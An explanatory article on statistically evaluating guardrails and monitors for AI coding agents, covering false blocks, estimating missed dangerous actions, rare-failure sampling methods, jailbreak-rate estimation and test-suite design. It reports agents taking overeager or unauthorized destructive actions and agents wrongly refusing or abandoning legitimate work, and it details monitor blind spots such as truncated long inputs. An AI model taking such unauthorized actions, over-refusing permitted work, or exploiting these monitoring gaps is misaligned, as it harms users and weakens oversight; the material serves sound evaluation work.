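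Repeated errors matter especially because, as Anthropic explains, auto mode has a limit of three blocks in a row, and reaching it ends the run if no person is there to take over. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three false blocks in a row would occur in about six of every million 100-action sessions. If false blocks trigger the limit more often than that, the errors are repeating.

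*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a repeating error in a trial of a monitor meant to catch fabricated text in an agent's output. On the first day, a rule against repeated boilerplate misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, and it would have misfired every day. The developers fixed the rule, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. An average over all 27 days would not give the false-alarm rate of either the old rule or the new one. Even with 26 days free of alarms, the 95% upper bound on the new rate is about 11% of days, assuming that the days are independent.

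Correlated errors also make a sample less informative than the same number of independent actions. If each session contributes m actions, and errors within a session have a correlation of ρ, then n actions give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 actions per session and a correlation of only 0.05, a sample of 10,000 actions is equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones, and the interval around 0.4% widens to roughly 0.2% to 0.8%. Taking one action from each of many sessions avoids most of this problem. A tester who samples whole sessions should compute the interval by resampling whole sessions.

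### What false blocks consist of

Knowing which kinds of safe actions a guardrail blocks helps its developers decide what to fix. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned a main cause to each of the 307 false positives that their guard model made on five benchmarks.

| Main cause | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
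| Poor-quality work mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorized action outside the system | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorized scope | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

The errors in the largest group occurred even though the training data included harmless uses of similar tools to keep the model from treating a tool's name as a sign of danger. The second group includes cases where, for example, a message contains a malicious instruction and the agent ignores it. In these cases, the model reacted to what the agent had read, even though the agent acted safely.

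These are shares of errors, not error rates. Harmless uses of sensitive tools may top the list because the model often misclassifies them or because the benchmarks contain many of them. Some benchmarks also test classification of completed tasks rather than proposed actions, so the mix of errors in live use could be quite different.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyzed 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorized a recipient only in free text, which the tested system's list of approved recipients did not take into account. More training would not prevent these false alarms, because the check never used that text. The other seven involved ambiguous policies, and human reviewers counted at least one of those as a real violation.

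### How configuration moves the rate

A guardrail's false-block rate can depend heavily on its settings. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tested a guardrail that combines fixed rules, a small classifier and a language model on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages, building software and sending email. With the default settings, the guardrail blocked none of the legitimate actions and stopped 277 of the attacks. With the maximum-security settings, it blocked 18 of the legitimate actions (36%) and stopped all 280 attacks.

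The small classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. It was trained to recognize prompt injections in text, and it labeled ordinary file contents, emails and web requests as injections with full confidence. The default settings exempt seven types of action from this classifier, including every type on which it made these errors, and send them to the language model instead. If Fokou chose the exemptions after seeing these 50 actions, the result of zero false blocks is partly due to tuning on the test.

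The language model caused the other four false blocks. Fokou attributes them to variation between runs, not to the stricter settings. The default settings could therefore produce some of them if he repeated the test.

Fifty cases are enough to show that the two settings differ, but not to show that the default has a low false-block rate. The default blocked none of the 50 safe actions, which gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on its false-block rate. The other setting blocked 18, which gives a 95% interval of 24% to 50%. Showing that a rate is below 0.4% would take about 750 safe actions without a false block.

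Changing what a guardrail checks can help more than making it stricter or looser. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied guards for cases where data changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. For example, an agent might plan to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. Publishing is still safe if someone then updates the snapshot's audit record, but not if someone withdraws the validation.

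They compared three guards on identical proposed actions, including 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless:

- A guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked 100% of the harmless cases.
- A guard that reacted only when the record itself had changed blocked 80%.
- A guard that rechecked the conditions for the action's safety blocked none.

All three guards prevented every unsafe write under the conditions declared in advance. Of all the test cases, including those with harmful changes, 29.0%, 38.1% and 74.4% ended in safe completion, respectively. However, the third guard depends on a complete list of conditions, and it let through all five extra hazards that its list did not cover.

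### The cost in lost work

A false block may lead to a single retry, as it usually does in auto mode, or end the whole task. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, single retries add about 0.4 tool calls to a 100-action task. If every false block ended the task instead, a third of such tasks would fail. If one in ten did, about 4% would fail.

A tester should record what happens after each block. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the guardrail first gives a blocked agent corrective feedback and lets it try again. The guardrail makes the block permanent and alerts a person only if the agent runs out of retries. Counting first blocks and permanent blocks separately shows how often the agent recovers.

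*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that carry out instructions in a physical setting, and it appears that they rarely recovered from false blocks. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. With a guardrail that had a false-positive rate of 26.76%, it completed 45.15%. Giving the same guardrail a camera image lowered the false-positive rate to 18.12%, and the agent completed 50.67%. Compared with having no guardrail, the agent completed 27% fewer safe tasks without the image and 18% fewer with it. These reductions almost equal the false-positive rates, as one would expect if each false block ended a task.

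The direct way to measure lost work is to run the same tasks with and without the guardrail, several times each, from identical starting conditions. *AgentGuard* (2026) did this with Claude Code on 100 tasks, three times per condition. AgentGuard gives the agent written safety instructions instead of blocking its actions, but the test design works for either approach. Each task contained legitimate work and one step designed to provoke bad behavior. Three reviewers checked whether the agent had finished all the legitimate work that remained safe and possible.

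It did so in 49.0% of runs without the instructions and 42.0% with them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so the test can't rule out either a serious loss or no loss at all. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop from about 50% would require roughly 2,500 independent runs in each condition.

Reading individual runs gives more detail than comparing completion rates. The reviewers found that the agent had wrongly refused, skipped or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 runs with the instructions, and in none without them. In 55 runs, they attributed some loss of legitimate work to the instructions, although the number of fully completed runs fell by only 21. The reviewers could tell which runs had the instructions, which may have influenced their judgments. The instructions were still worthwhile by the paper's broadest measure,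 since the share of runs that were both safe and complete rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

The loss also depends on the tasks. Zheng, Li and colleagues ran one agent on three benchmarks, with and without StepGuard. With StepGuard, completion of harmless tasks rose from 89.7% to 90.7% on the first benchmark, but fell from 73.3% to 66.7% on the second and from 70.9% to 52.8% on the third.

### Look-alike safe cases

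Test suites often include safe actions that closely resemble dangerous ones, because these show where a guardrail starts blocking. But the false-block rate on these look-alikes is a poor guide to how often the guardrail will interrupt ordinary work. Suppose a guardrail blocks 30% of look-alikes and 0.1% of other safe actions. If look-alikes make up 1% of safe traffic, the overall false-block rate is about 0.4%. If they make up 5%, it is about 1.6%. A test consisting only of look-alikes would give 30% in both cases.

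*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) also warns against reading its results as rates for production traffic. Its pattern-based guardrail had a precision of 73.3% and a recall of 68.8% on deliberately difficult cases. To turn a look-alike rate into a traffic rate, a tester needs to know how common look-alikes are, which again requires a random sample of traffic.

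Pal and colleagues' guardrail had a false-block rate of 3.6% on a purpose-built benchmark and below 1% in production, although the production agents did different work from the simulated agents in the benchmark.

The measured rate of false blocks can depend on how testers sample real traffic. Pal and colleagues tested several candidate guardrail models on legitimate requests to one production agent. One small model blocked 51% of the most frequent requests but 33% of randomly chosen ones. A larger model blocked 7% of the random requests and 15% of a broader collection. Only the random sample estimates how often the guardrail would block a typical legitimate request.

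## Estimating misses when dangerous actions are rare

A random sample of ordinary actions is enough to measure false blocks, but it contains too few dangerous actions to measure misses. A tester can collect dangerous actions that people have already noticed, or search selectively through the actions the guardrail allowed. A newer option is to make a model fail more often than normal, then correct the estimate for that change.

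### What 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode corresponds to about 9 misses among 52 real overeager actions. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate falls between three and four misses out of 52, a discrepancy that remains unexplained. Three misses would give an interval of 2% to 16%, and four would give 3% to 18%.

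Narrowing the interval around 17% to five percentage points on either side would take about 220 cases. Anthropic plans to expand the set, which is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt. Synthetic cases are much easier to get. Anthropic used 1,000 generated data leaks to estimate a miss rate between 4.4% and 7.3% for that kind of attack, but those cases don't measure how often overeager actions are missed.

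Collecting more cases from employees' refusals and later flags would still leave out the dangerous actions that nobody noticed. There may be many of these, since Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

The unnoticed actions may also be harder for a classifier to recognize. Suppose there are as many unnoticed dangerous actions as noticed ones, and the classifier misses 17% of the noticed ones but half of the unnoticed ones. Its overall miss rate is then about 34%, which is outside the interval calculated from the 52 cases.

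Anthropic also used its set of real overeager actions to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier receives. A guardrail usually does better on cases that guided its design than on new ones, which is another reason to suspect that 17% is too low.

### Auditing the allowed actions

Every miss is an action that the guardrail allowed. Suppose there are a million allowed actions and 17 of them are misses, roughly as in the first section's example, where the guardrail also blocked 83 dangerous actions. Suppose also that a tester has time to label 10,000 of the allowed actions.

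If the tester picks the 10,000 actions at random, they will contain 0.17 misses on average, and there is an 84% chance that they contain none. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 10,000 actions is still consistent with up to about 300 in the million. If the guardrail correctly blocked 83 dangerous actions and missed 300, it missed 78% of them.

A stratified audit divides the actions into groups and samples some groups at a higher rate than others. Suppose a separate model gives every allowed action a risk score, and the 1% of actions with the highest scores include 80% of the misses. The tester labels 5,000 actions from that 1% and 5,000 from the rest.

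| | Allowed actions | Misses among them | Actions labeled | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by risk score | 10,000 | 13.6 | 5,000 | 6.8 |
| The rest | 990,000 | 3.4 | 5,000 | 0.02 |

With the same amount of labeling, the tester now finds about 7 misses. If the tester finds 7 in the top group, the estimate for that group is 14, with a 95% interval from 8 to 24. But finding none among the 5,000 labeled actions from the rest is still consistent with up to about 594 misses there. This limit is higher than the random audit's 300 because only half of the labels went to the group that contains nearly all the actions.

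A stratified audit is therefore good at finding examples of misses and showing that the miss rate is not close to zero, but poor at showing that the rate is low. To show that the remaining actions contained fewer than 17 misses, the tester would have to label about 160,000 of them and find no misses.

The assumption that 1% of actions contains 80% of misses is also optimistic. If Anthropic's published rates for auto mode held in this example, the first stage would flag about 10 of the 17 misses, and the second stage would then release them along with about 81,000 safe actions. Labeling 5,000 actions from this released group would find only 0.6 misses on average.

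Scores from the guardrail's own classifier also leave out actions that never reach it, such as project edits in auto mode. A risk score has to cover those actions too, and it should come from a model that is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Weighting by sampling probability

To combine the groups, the tester weights each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. If action i had a probability πᵢ of being in the sample, then:

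estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the misses found

In the example, the tester labels half of the top group and one in 198 of the rest, so each miss found counts as 2 in the top group and 198 in the rest. A bad risk score makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as every action had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

The estimate from a single audit can be far off. About 98% of such audits would find no misses in the rest and estimate its total at zero, when the true number is 3 or 4. The others would find at least one miss and estimate the total at 198 or more. The average over many audits is right, but a tester normally does only one.

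The weighted estimate also depends on accurate labels. If labelers recognize only half of the dangerous actions they read, the estimate will be half of what it should be. Marking safe actions as dangerous can cause a larger error. If labelers do this to one safe action in 5,000, the sample from the rest will contain one false miss on average, which adds 198 to the estimated total. Any apparent miss from a lightly sampled group is worth checking again, preferably by looking at what the action did.

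Weighting the sample cannot correct for actions that had no chance of being selected, such as tool calls missing from the log and everything agents did in sessions with the guardrail switched off.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many dangerous actions nobody has found.

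Suppose that users' reports identify 30 dangerous actions, an automated review of the same sessions also identifies 30, and 8 actions appear on both lists. The review found 8 of the 30 that users reported, or about 27%. If it found the same share of all dangerous actions, its 30 cases are 27% of the total, which is therefore about 112:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists = 30 × 30 / 8

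The two lists contain 52 different actions, so about 60 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because only 8 actions appear on both lists. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to about 106, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 150.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an action neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, obvious actions such as deleting a production database tend to be on both lists, while subtle ones tend to be on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were another 200 dangerous actions that neither users nor the review could recognize, the lists would not change, and neither would the estimate.

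The lists can also overlap too little. If a user refuses an action, it never runs, so a later review that looks for damage cannot find it. The formula would then overestimate the total. This could affect Anthropic's 52 cases, but Anthropic does not publish how many came from each source or from both.

Even a correct estimate of the total number of dangerous actions leaves the miss rate uncertain, because we don't know how many of the undiscovered actions the guardrail blocked. Suppose it missed 9 of the 52 known actions and 60 others exist. Its miss rate could be anywhere from 8%, if it blocked all 60, to 62%, if it missed them all. The two-list estimate is most useful as a warning about how many dangerous actions remain undiscovered.

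### Importance sampling

Audits and lists depend on dangerous actions that have already happened. In 2026, several research groups published methods for estimating the probability of language-model failures too rare to observe directly. They tested these methods on generated text and classifier outputs, not on guardrails, but the same reasoning could in principle apply to an agent taking a dangerous action that its guardrail allows.

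Direct sampling means running the model many times and counting failures. If the failure probability is μ, estimating it with a standard error of 10% of μ takes about 100/μ runs. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, that is about ten million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing runs from an altered model that fails more often:

1. Alter the model so that the failure becomes common.
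2. Draw N runs from the altered model.
3. For each run y that shows the failure, compute a weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the run's probability under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the altered one.
4. Add up these weights and divide by N.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs of the altered model show the failure, and each of those 200 was 10,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original. Each failing run then has a weight of 0.0001, and the original model's estimated failure probability is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 50,000.

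The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. Its precision depends on two things, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate as follows:

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the altered model's runs that show the failure. D measures how much the mix of failures differs between the two models, and is zero when the altered model makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor. With 1,000 runs and r = 0.2, the standard error is about 6% of μ if D is zero, but 71% if D is 100. For a precise estimate, the altered model therefore has to fail often and with a mix of failures similar to the original's.

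That becomes harder as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens (words or parts of words). If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the altered model does, the run's weight is about 17,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues train the altered model by adjusting the original's parameters. One part of the training objective pushes the model toward the failure, and another penalizes it for departing too far from the original. They test the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which are small models by current standards. In most events, a particular token appears in a passage of up to 50 tokens. Such events are not dangerous, but their true probabilities can be calculated accurately even when as low as one in a billion.

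The method needed about 1,100 runs to estimate an event's probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. The events had probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token passages. Training the altered model took another 38,400 runs for each event, but counting all computation, the method was still about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling.

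The advantage was much smaller for more complicated events. For events in which three particular words all appeared, in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold. For a three-word event with a probability of 1 in 5,000, the method took more than four times as much computation as direct sampling, because of the training.

### When the altered model fails differently

The weights of the failures in a sample can be steady and reasonable even if the altered model almost never produces some other important kind of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how large the resulting errors can be.

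One study tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, after further training to write secure code. In one test, the model had to write code that compared two secret tokens safely. It failed if it used an ordinary equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, so measuring the failure rates before and after the security training took a few hundred thousand runs.

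Their method, ALE, uses the change that the security training made to the model's token probabilities. Reversing that change, and pushing it further in the reverse direction, makes insecure code common. ALE then works backward from the altered model:

1. Generate unlabeled runs at several strengths of the reversal, and use how far the outputs shift to choose one strength, a.
2. Label about 1,000 new runs at that strength and compute the failure rate P(a).
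3. Use the token probabilities of the failing runs to compute s, the rate at which the logarithm of P changes with the strength.
4. Extrapolate to the strength b that corresponds to the model of interest, using log P(b) ≈ log P(a) + (b − a)s.

In 41 test cases with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, which may not hold.

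Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same labeled runs. It worked well when the failure could take only one form, but it was sometimes far off on longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways. In two cases, the altered model's failures included none of the failing programs found in the direct samples. The importance-sampling estimate was about 1% of the direct count in one case and 11 times as large in the other. Extrapolation came within about a third of the direct count in both, though elsewhere it was too low by a factor of eight and too high by a factor of five.

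An auditor would not know which case applied. The researchers could compare the altered model's failures with the real ones only because they had also done the direct sampling that the method is meant to replace.

The same problem could easily arise with guardrails. Auto mode's known misses are mostly cases where it misjudged whether the user had consented to an action. If an altered agent mainly produced blatantly destructive actions that no user had asked for, the guardrail would probably catch most of them, and the test would include few of the consent cases it tends to miss.

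### Weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble leaves the model unchanged and shifts effort toward runs that seem to be heading for a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted the technique from physical simulation:

1. Start N runs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every run to the next checkpoint.
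3. Sort the partial runs into bins according to how close they seem to be to the failure.
4. Choose how many runs each bin should have. Fill the bin by drawing from its current runs in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat until the runs are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the failure.

Suppose a promising bin contains one run with a weight of 1/1,000. The tester could replace it with ten copies, each with a weight of 1/10,000, and let them continue separately. If two of them end in failure, they contribute 2/10,000 to the estimate. Copying the run gives the tester ten chances to observe a failure without increasing the total weight.

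The estimate is correct on average however the tester sorts the runs, but poor sorting can make it far less efficient than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of sorting on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story from one prompt about once in 80,000 runs. The best method grouped runs by the model's internal activity at first and later by a toxicity score. They estimated that it was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient, and random sorting 0.18 times.

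Across 40 repetitions, the best method's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, close to the reference value of 1.24. But their standard deviation was 2.00, so even with this method, a single repetition would have been a poor guide to the true rate.

The group also tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. In the three categories of harm reported in the main results for Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%. Those rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the failures were much more common than the toxic stories.

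In Liu and colleagues' method, every run comes from the original model, so a tester can change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same runs. This could help with guardrails, where testers disagree about what counts as dangerous. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, estimates from one version of their method stayed within 3% of the reference rates. Estimates from two methods that had concentrated their sampling on the original definition were off by 16% to 61%.

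### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. It needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. If L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K are increasing score thresholds, and reaching L_K counts as failure, then:

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K, given score ≥ L_K₋₁)

Testers commonly draw a set of cases and set the first threshold so that a tenth of them exceed it. They then copy those cases and change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the threshold. They set the next threshold so that a tenth of the new set exceed it. If reaching failure takes five such steps, its probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 cases per step, this takes about 100,000 samples instead of the ten million that direct sampling would need.

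In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They changed the model's internal activity directly instead of searching through text, so some of the internal states they reached may not correspond to any real input.

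The two importance-sampling methods in the comparison often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Splitting was about as accurate or more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the method that overestimated did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A guardrail tester who worries more about understating the miss rate than overstating it might reasonably prefer that method.

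*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often jailbreaks would succeed across a population of users, a small fraction of whom are attackers. Its score measures how close a response is, in a safety classifier's internal representation, to known failures. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction.

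The references were also indirect. Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, which was 5% to 25% of the time, and multiplied that rate by an assumed fraction of users who are attackers. If 10% of attacks succeed and one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the result is 1 in 10,000. Most of the rarity therefore comes from the assumption about users, so agreement with such a reference is weak evidence that the method can find failures that are rare even among attacks.

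The score does not identify jailbreaks perfectly, so SCARCE corrects for its errors:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Here, a high score counts as a detected jailbreak, and precision and recall are both calculated from labeled examples. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack but kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the correction with examples of the new attack reduced the error to about 3%. A guardrail tester could apply the same formula to an automated reviewer's flags, but would need to know the reviewer's recall, which is as hard to measure as the guardrail's.

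SCARCE also comes with a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence and under the paper's assumptions, its estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability of a high score. There is no similar limit on how much it can underestimate that probability, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### From generated text to agents with tools

None of these five papers tests an agent that uses tools, or a guardrail. Importance sampling would be the simplest to adapt. A tester could alter an agent so that it proposes more dangerous actions, run the guardrail on the first dangerous action in each episode, and weight each episode up to that point as before:

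miss rate ≈ total weight of the dangerous actions allowed / total weight of all the dangerous actions

Tool results do not need their own weights if the tools respond the same way to both agents after the same sequence of events. A fixed test environment can meet this condition, but a live website or shared database may not, because its contents can change between runs.

Episode length is a more serious obstacle. The token experiments used passages of at most 50 tokens, while an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one episode. Small differences between the original and altered agents would multiply over thousands of tokens, so a few episodes could end up with almost all the weight. A tester could start each run shortly before the dangerous step, but the result would then apply only to the situations chosen as starting points.

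Weighted ensembles avoid these weights but require the tester to copy an episode partway through. With text, the tester copies the words so far, but with an agent, each copy also needs its own version of the files, running programs and databases. If two copies share a database and one deletes a table, the other is no longer a valid continuation of the original episode. Virtual machines can reproduce most local state, but a tester usually can't duplicate an outside company's service.

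Weighted ensembles and splitting also need some sign that a failure is approaching. A story may become toxic gradually, but an agent can work normally for an hour and then delete the wrong folder with one command. If nothing earlier in that run distinguishes it from the others, neither method has a useful way to decide which runs to copy. The toxic-story results suggest that a poor choice could be worse than direct sampling.

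When dangerous actions are rare, an automated judge's false alarms, like a guardrail's, can far outnumber the real cases. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a code parser and executable tests to identify failures. Checking the effects of an agent's actions could only partly avoid it, because whether those actions were authorized would still have to be judged.

Importance sampling and ALE are also limited by access, because they need the probability of each token under both the original and the altered model. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, and anyone can compute them for open models, but an outside auditor of a closed product usually can't get them.

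Finally, most of these experiments measure failures for one prompt at a time. Real users give agents many kinds of tasks, and the overall miss rate depends on how common each kind is and how often it leads to dangerous actions. A tester would need to repeat the estimate over a representative sample of tasks. Attacks have no fixed distribution to sample from, so these methods could estimate how often an agent makes its own mistakes but not how often new attacks will succeed.

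A sensible first experiment would use an open model, short tasks in isolated containers, and a dangerous action that occurs in about 1 of 1,000 episodes. Running 100,000 episodes directly would produce about 100 dangerous actions, enough to check whether a faster method gives the right frequency and mix of cases. The estimate of a guardrail's miss rate would still be imprecise. If the guardrail missed 17 of 100 dangerous actions, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 26%.

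## Writing a test suite and grading it with mutation testing

Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to show how a guardrail handles each kind, so testers also write their own. A written test suite can cover every rule, including rules that ordinary work almost never triggers. But the tester chooses the mix of cases, so the suite's miss rate applies only to that mix.

The tester also needs to know whether the suite would reveal a fault in the guardrail. Mutation testing measures this by deliberately adding faults to the guardrail and counting how many the suite detects.

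### Choosing the cases

A tester can start by listing the harms the guardrail should prevent, the tools the agent can use, and the degrees of authorization a user might give. Four harms, four tools and five degrees of authorization, for example, give 80 combinations. The tester discards the impossible ones and writes several cases for each of the rest. Working through the combinations helps the tester avoid gaps, such as writing fifty cases about deleting files and none about sending messages.

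Authorization needs its own list because it can change an action's label while the command stays the same. For example, an agent might propose deleting a folder called "old-exports":

| What the user said | Label |
|---|---|
| "Delete old-exports" | Safe |
| "Clear out the exports we don't need" | Depends on the labeling rule |
| Nothing about deleting | Dangerous |
| "Don't delete any exports" | Dangerous |
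| Nothing, but a web page told the agent to delete it | Dangerous |

The second row resembles the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used to test auto mode. It is best to report such cases separately.

Each dangerous case also needs a safe look-alike. Otherwise a guardrail that blocked every command containing the word "delete" could get a perfect score. Good look-alikes for a deletion include a dry run that only lists what the command would delete, a move to the trash, and a note that quotes a deletion command. The tester can then count the pairs in which the guardrail gets both cases right. A guardrail that blocked 80% of actions at random would have a recall of 80%, but it would get both cases right in only 16% of pairs.

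*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, suggests two more measures of a suite's breadth. These are the share of the agent's tools that the suite uses at least once and the share of tool settings that it tries at their extremes, such as empty lists and very long strings.

### Holding out whole families

Test writers often write many cases from one scenario by changing a file name, a tool or the wording of the request. Cases in such a family tend to pass or fail together.

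If test cases come in families of 25 similar cases and a tester holds out 40% of all cases at random, practically every held-out case will closely resemble some of the cases used to tune the guardrail, and the held-out results will look too good. Holding out whole families avoids this. Even so, a held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each look at the results can influence the next change to the guardrail.

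Confidence intervals should treat the family as the unit too. With 44 families, the tester can use a family bootstrap:

1. Draw 44 families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the miss rate from all the cases in the families drawn.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the guardrail made no errors, the tester can use the rule of three instead, counting families rather than cases. A guardrail with no errors in 44 families could still fail in up to 6.6% of families like them, whether each family has 5 cases or 500.

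### Beno's test of 28 rules

Beno's study of guardrails for coding agents uses most of this design. Beno works at Agent Approve, which has such a guardrail in beta and used the results to choose its models and default rules. The dataset, rule texts and test code are public.

In this guardrail, a decision model reads each proposed action and a list of rules. A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each question in a single pass, without writing any text, which makes it fast and cheap to run. One question here, for example, is whether the action permanently deletes something. A rule triggers if its probability is at least 0.5, and ordinary code then decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

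The suite has 2,643 synthetic tool calls in 106 families of 18 to 32 cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 wrote the cases and labeled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 then labeled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of individual labels, and an adjudication step settled the rest.

Beno used 62 families for development and held out the other 44, which contained 1,108 tool calls. Before running any model, Beno recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the held-out set so that any later change could be detected. The main results cover 23 rules that block or ask by default and that a model can judge from the tool call alone.

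Beno tested 22 decision models and two general-purpose models. One decision model went out of service before the main comparison, leaving 23. Each model judged the held-out actions twice, once with a one-sentence definition of each rule and once with examples and counterexamples added. For permanent deletion, the examples included emptying a file, and the counterexamples included dry runs and moves to the trash.

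The results for Jev 1.14, the decision model that Agent Approve chose, were:

| | Definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, counted by rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False-positive rate, counted by rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Safe actions interrupted, out of 252 | 77 (30.6%) | 12 (4.8%) |
| Dangerous actions with no violation detected, out of 768 | 3.1% | 1.3% |

The last row is lower than you might expect from the recall figures because each dangerous action broke about two rules on average. The guardrail has a chance to stop the action if it detects either violation.

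The share of safe actions interrupted fell by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13.2 to 40.8. Beno resampled by family, which made the interval roughly twice as wide as it would have been if the 252 actions had been treated as independent (about 20 to 32).

Examples raised recall on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 points, and lowered the false-positive rate on 21. Seven models reached a recall between 98.1% and 98.6%, which is too close to rank them. That half-point range is about 8 of the 1,610 rule violations in the held-out set, and at their 0.1% disagreement rate, the two labeling models would disagree on about 25 of the set's roughly 25,000 labels.

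To test whether the examples helped only because the models could match the command names in them, Beno replaced the names with general descriptions, such as the kind of operation a command performs. Recall changed by at most half a point for the ten strongest models tested but fell by 2 to 10 points for six weaker ones. Apparently, the strong models could already recognize the commands, and the examples helped them by showing the limits of each rule.

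### New scenarios and long inputs

After the first round of studies, Beno produced 16 new families with 320 cases in the same way. Adding examples raised recall for 22 of the 23 models and reduced interruptions for 21. For Jev 1.14, recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and interruptions fell from 15 of 60 safe actions to 4. The improvement therefore carried over to new scenarios, although final recall was lower than on the original held-out set. Beno had run models on these 16 families before making this comparison, and describes it as exploratory.

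Some decision models accept only short inputs, so Beno also tested a guardrail that keeps only the beginning of actions longer than 16 kilobytes. Recall on those actions fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of 21 models. When given examples, ten models detected every violation in the full actions, but all ten fell to 65.2% recall on the shortened ones. The identical result suggests that the evidence was in the part that was cut, so switching among these models would not have helped.

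Only 20 held-out actions were that long, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But a suite of short commands would not have revealed the problem. Agent Approve responded by choosing a different model for oversized actions.

### What Beno's labels measure

Beno's labels describe what an action does, whether or not the user authorized it. Under the deletion rule, removing a folder of generated files counts as a violation even if the user asked for it, so a guardrail that blocks the removal is scored as correct. The 98.2% recall therefore shows that the model recognizes kinds of action, which is easier than recognizing unauthorized ones. The 4.8% interruption rate leaves out authorized actions that break a rule.

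That rate also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work. Many of the safe actions were deliberately written to look like dangerous ones, and the suite has more short actions than Beno intended. Three-quarters of the cases were under one kilobyte, while the target, based on Beno's own agent sessions, was 55%.

A more serious concern is that the same two models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the cases, the labels and the examples. They wrote their examples without seeing the cases, but they used the same rulebook that governed the labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing the decision models the labelers' conventions. Beno acknowledges that an apparent miss by a model given only definitions may be a narrower but defensible reading of the rule.

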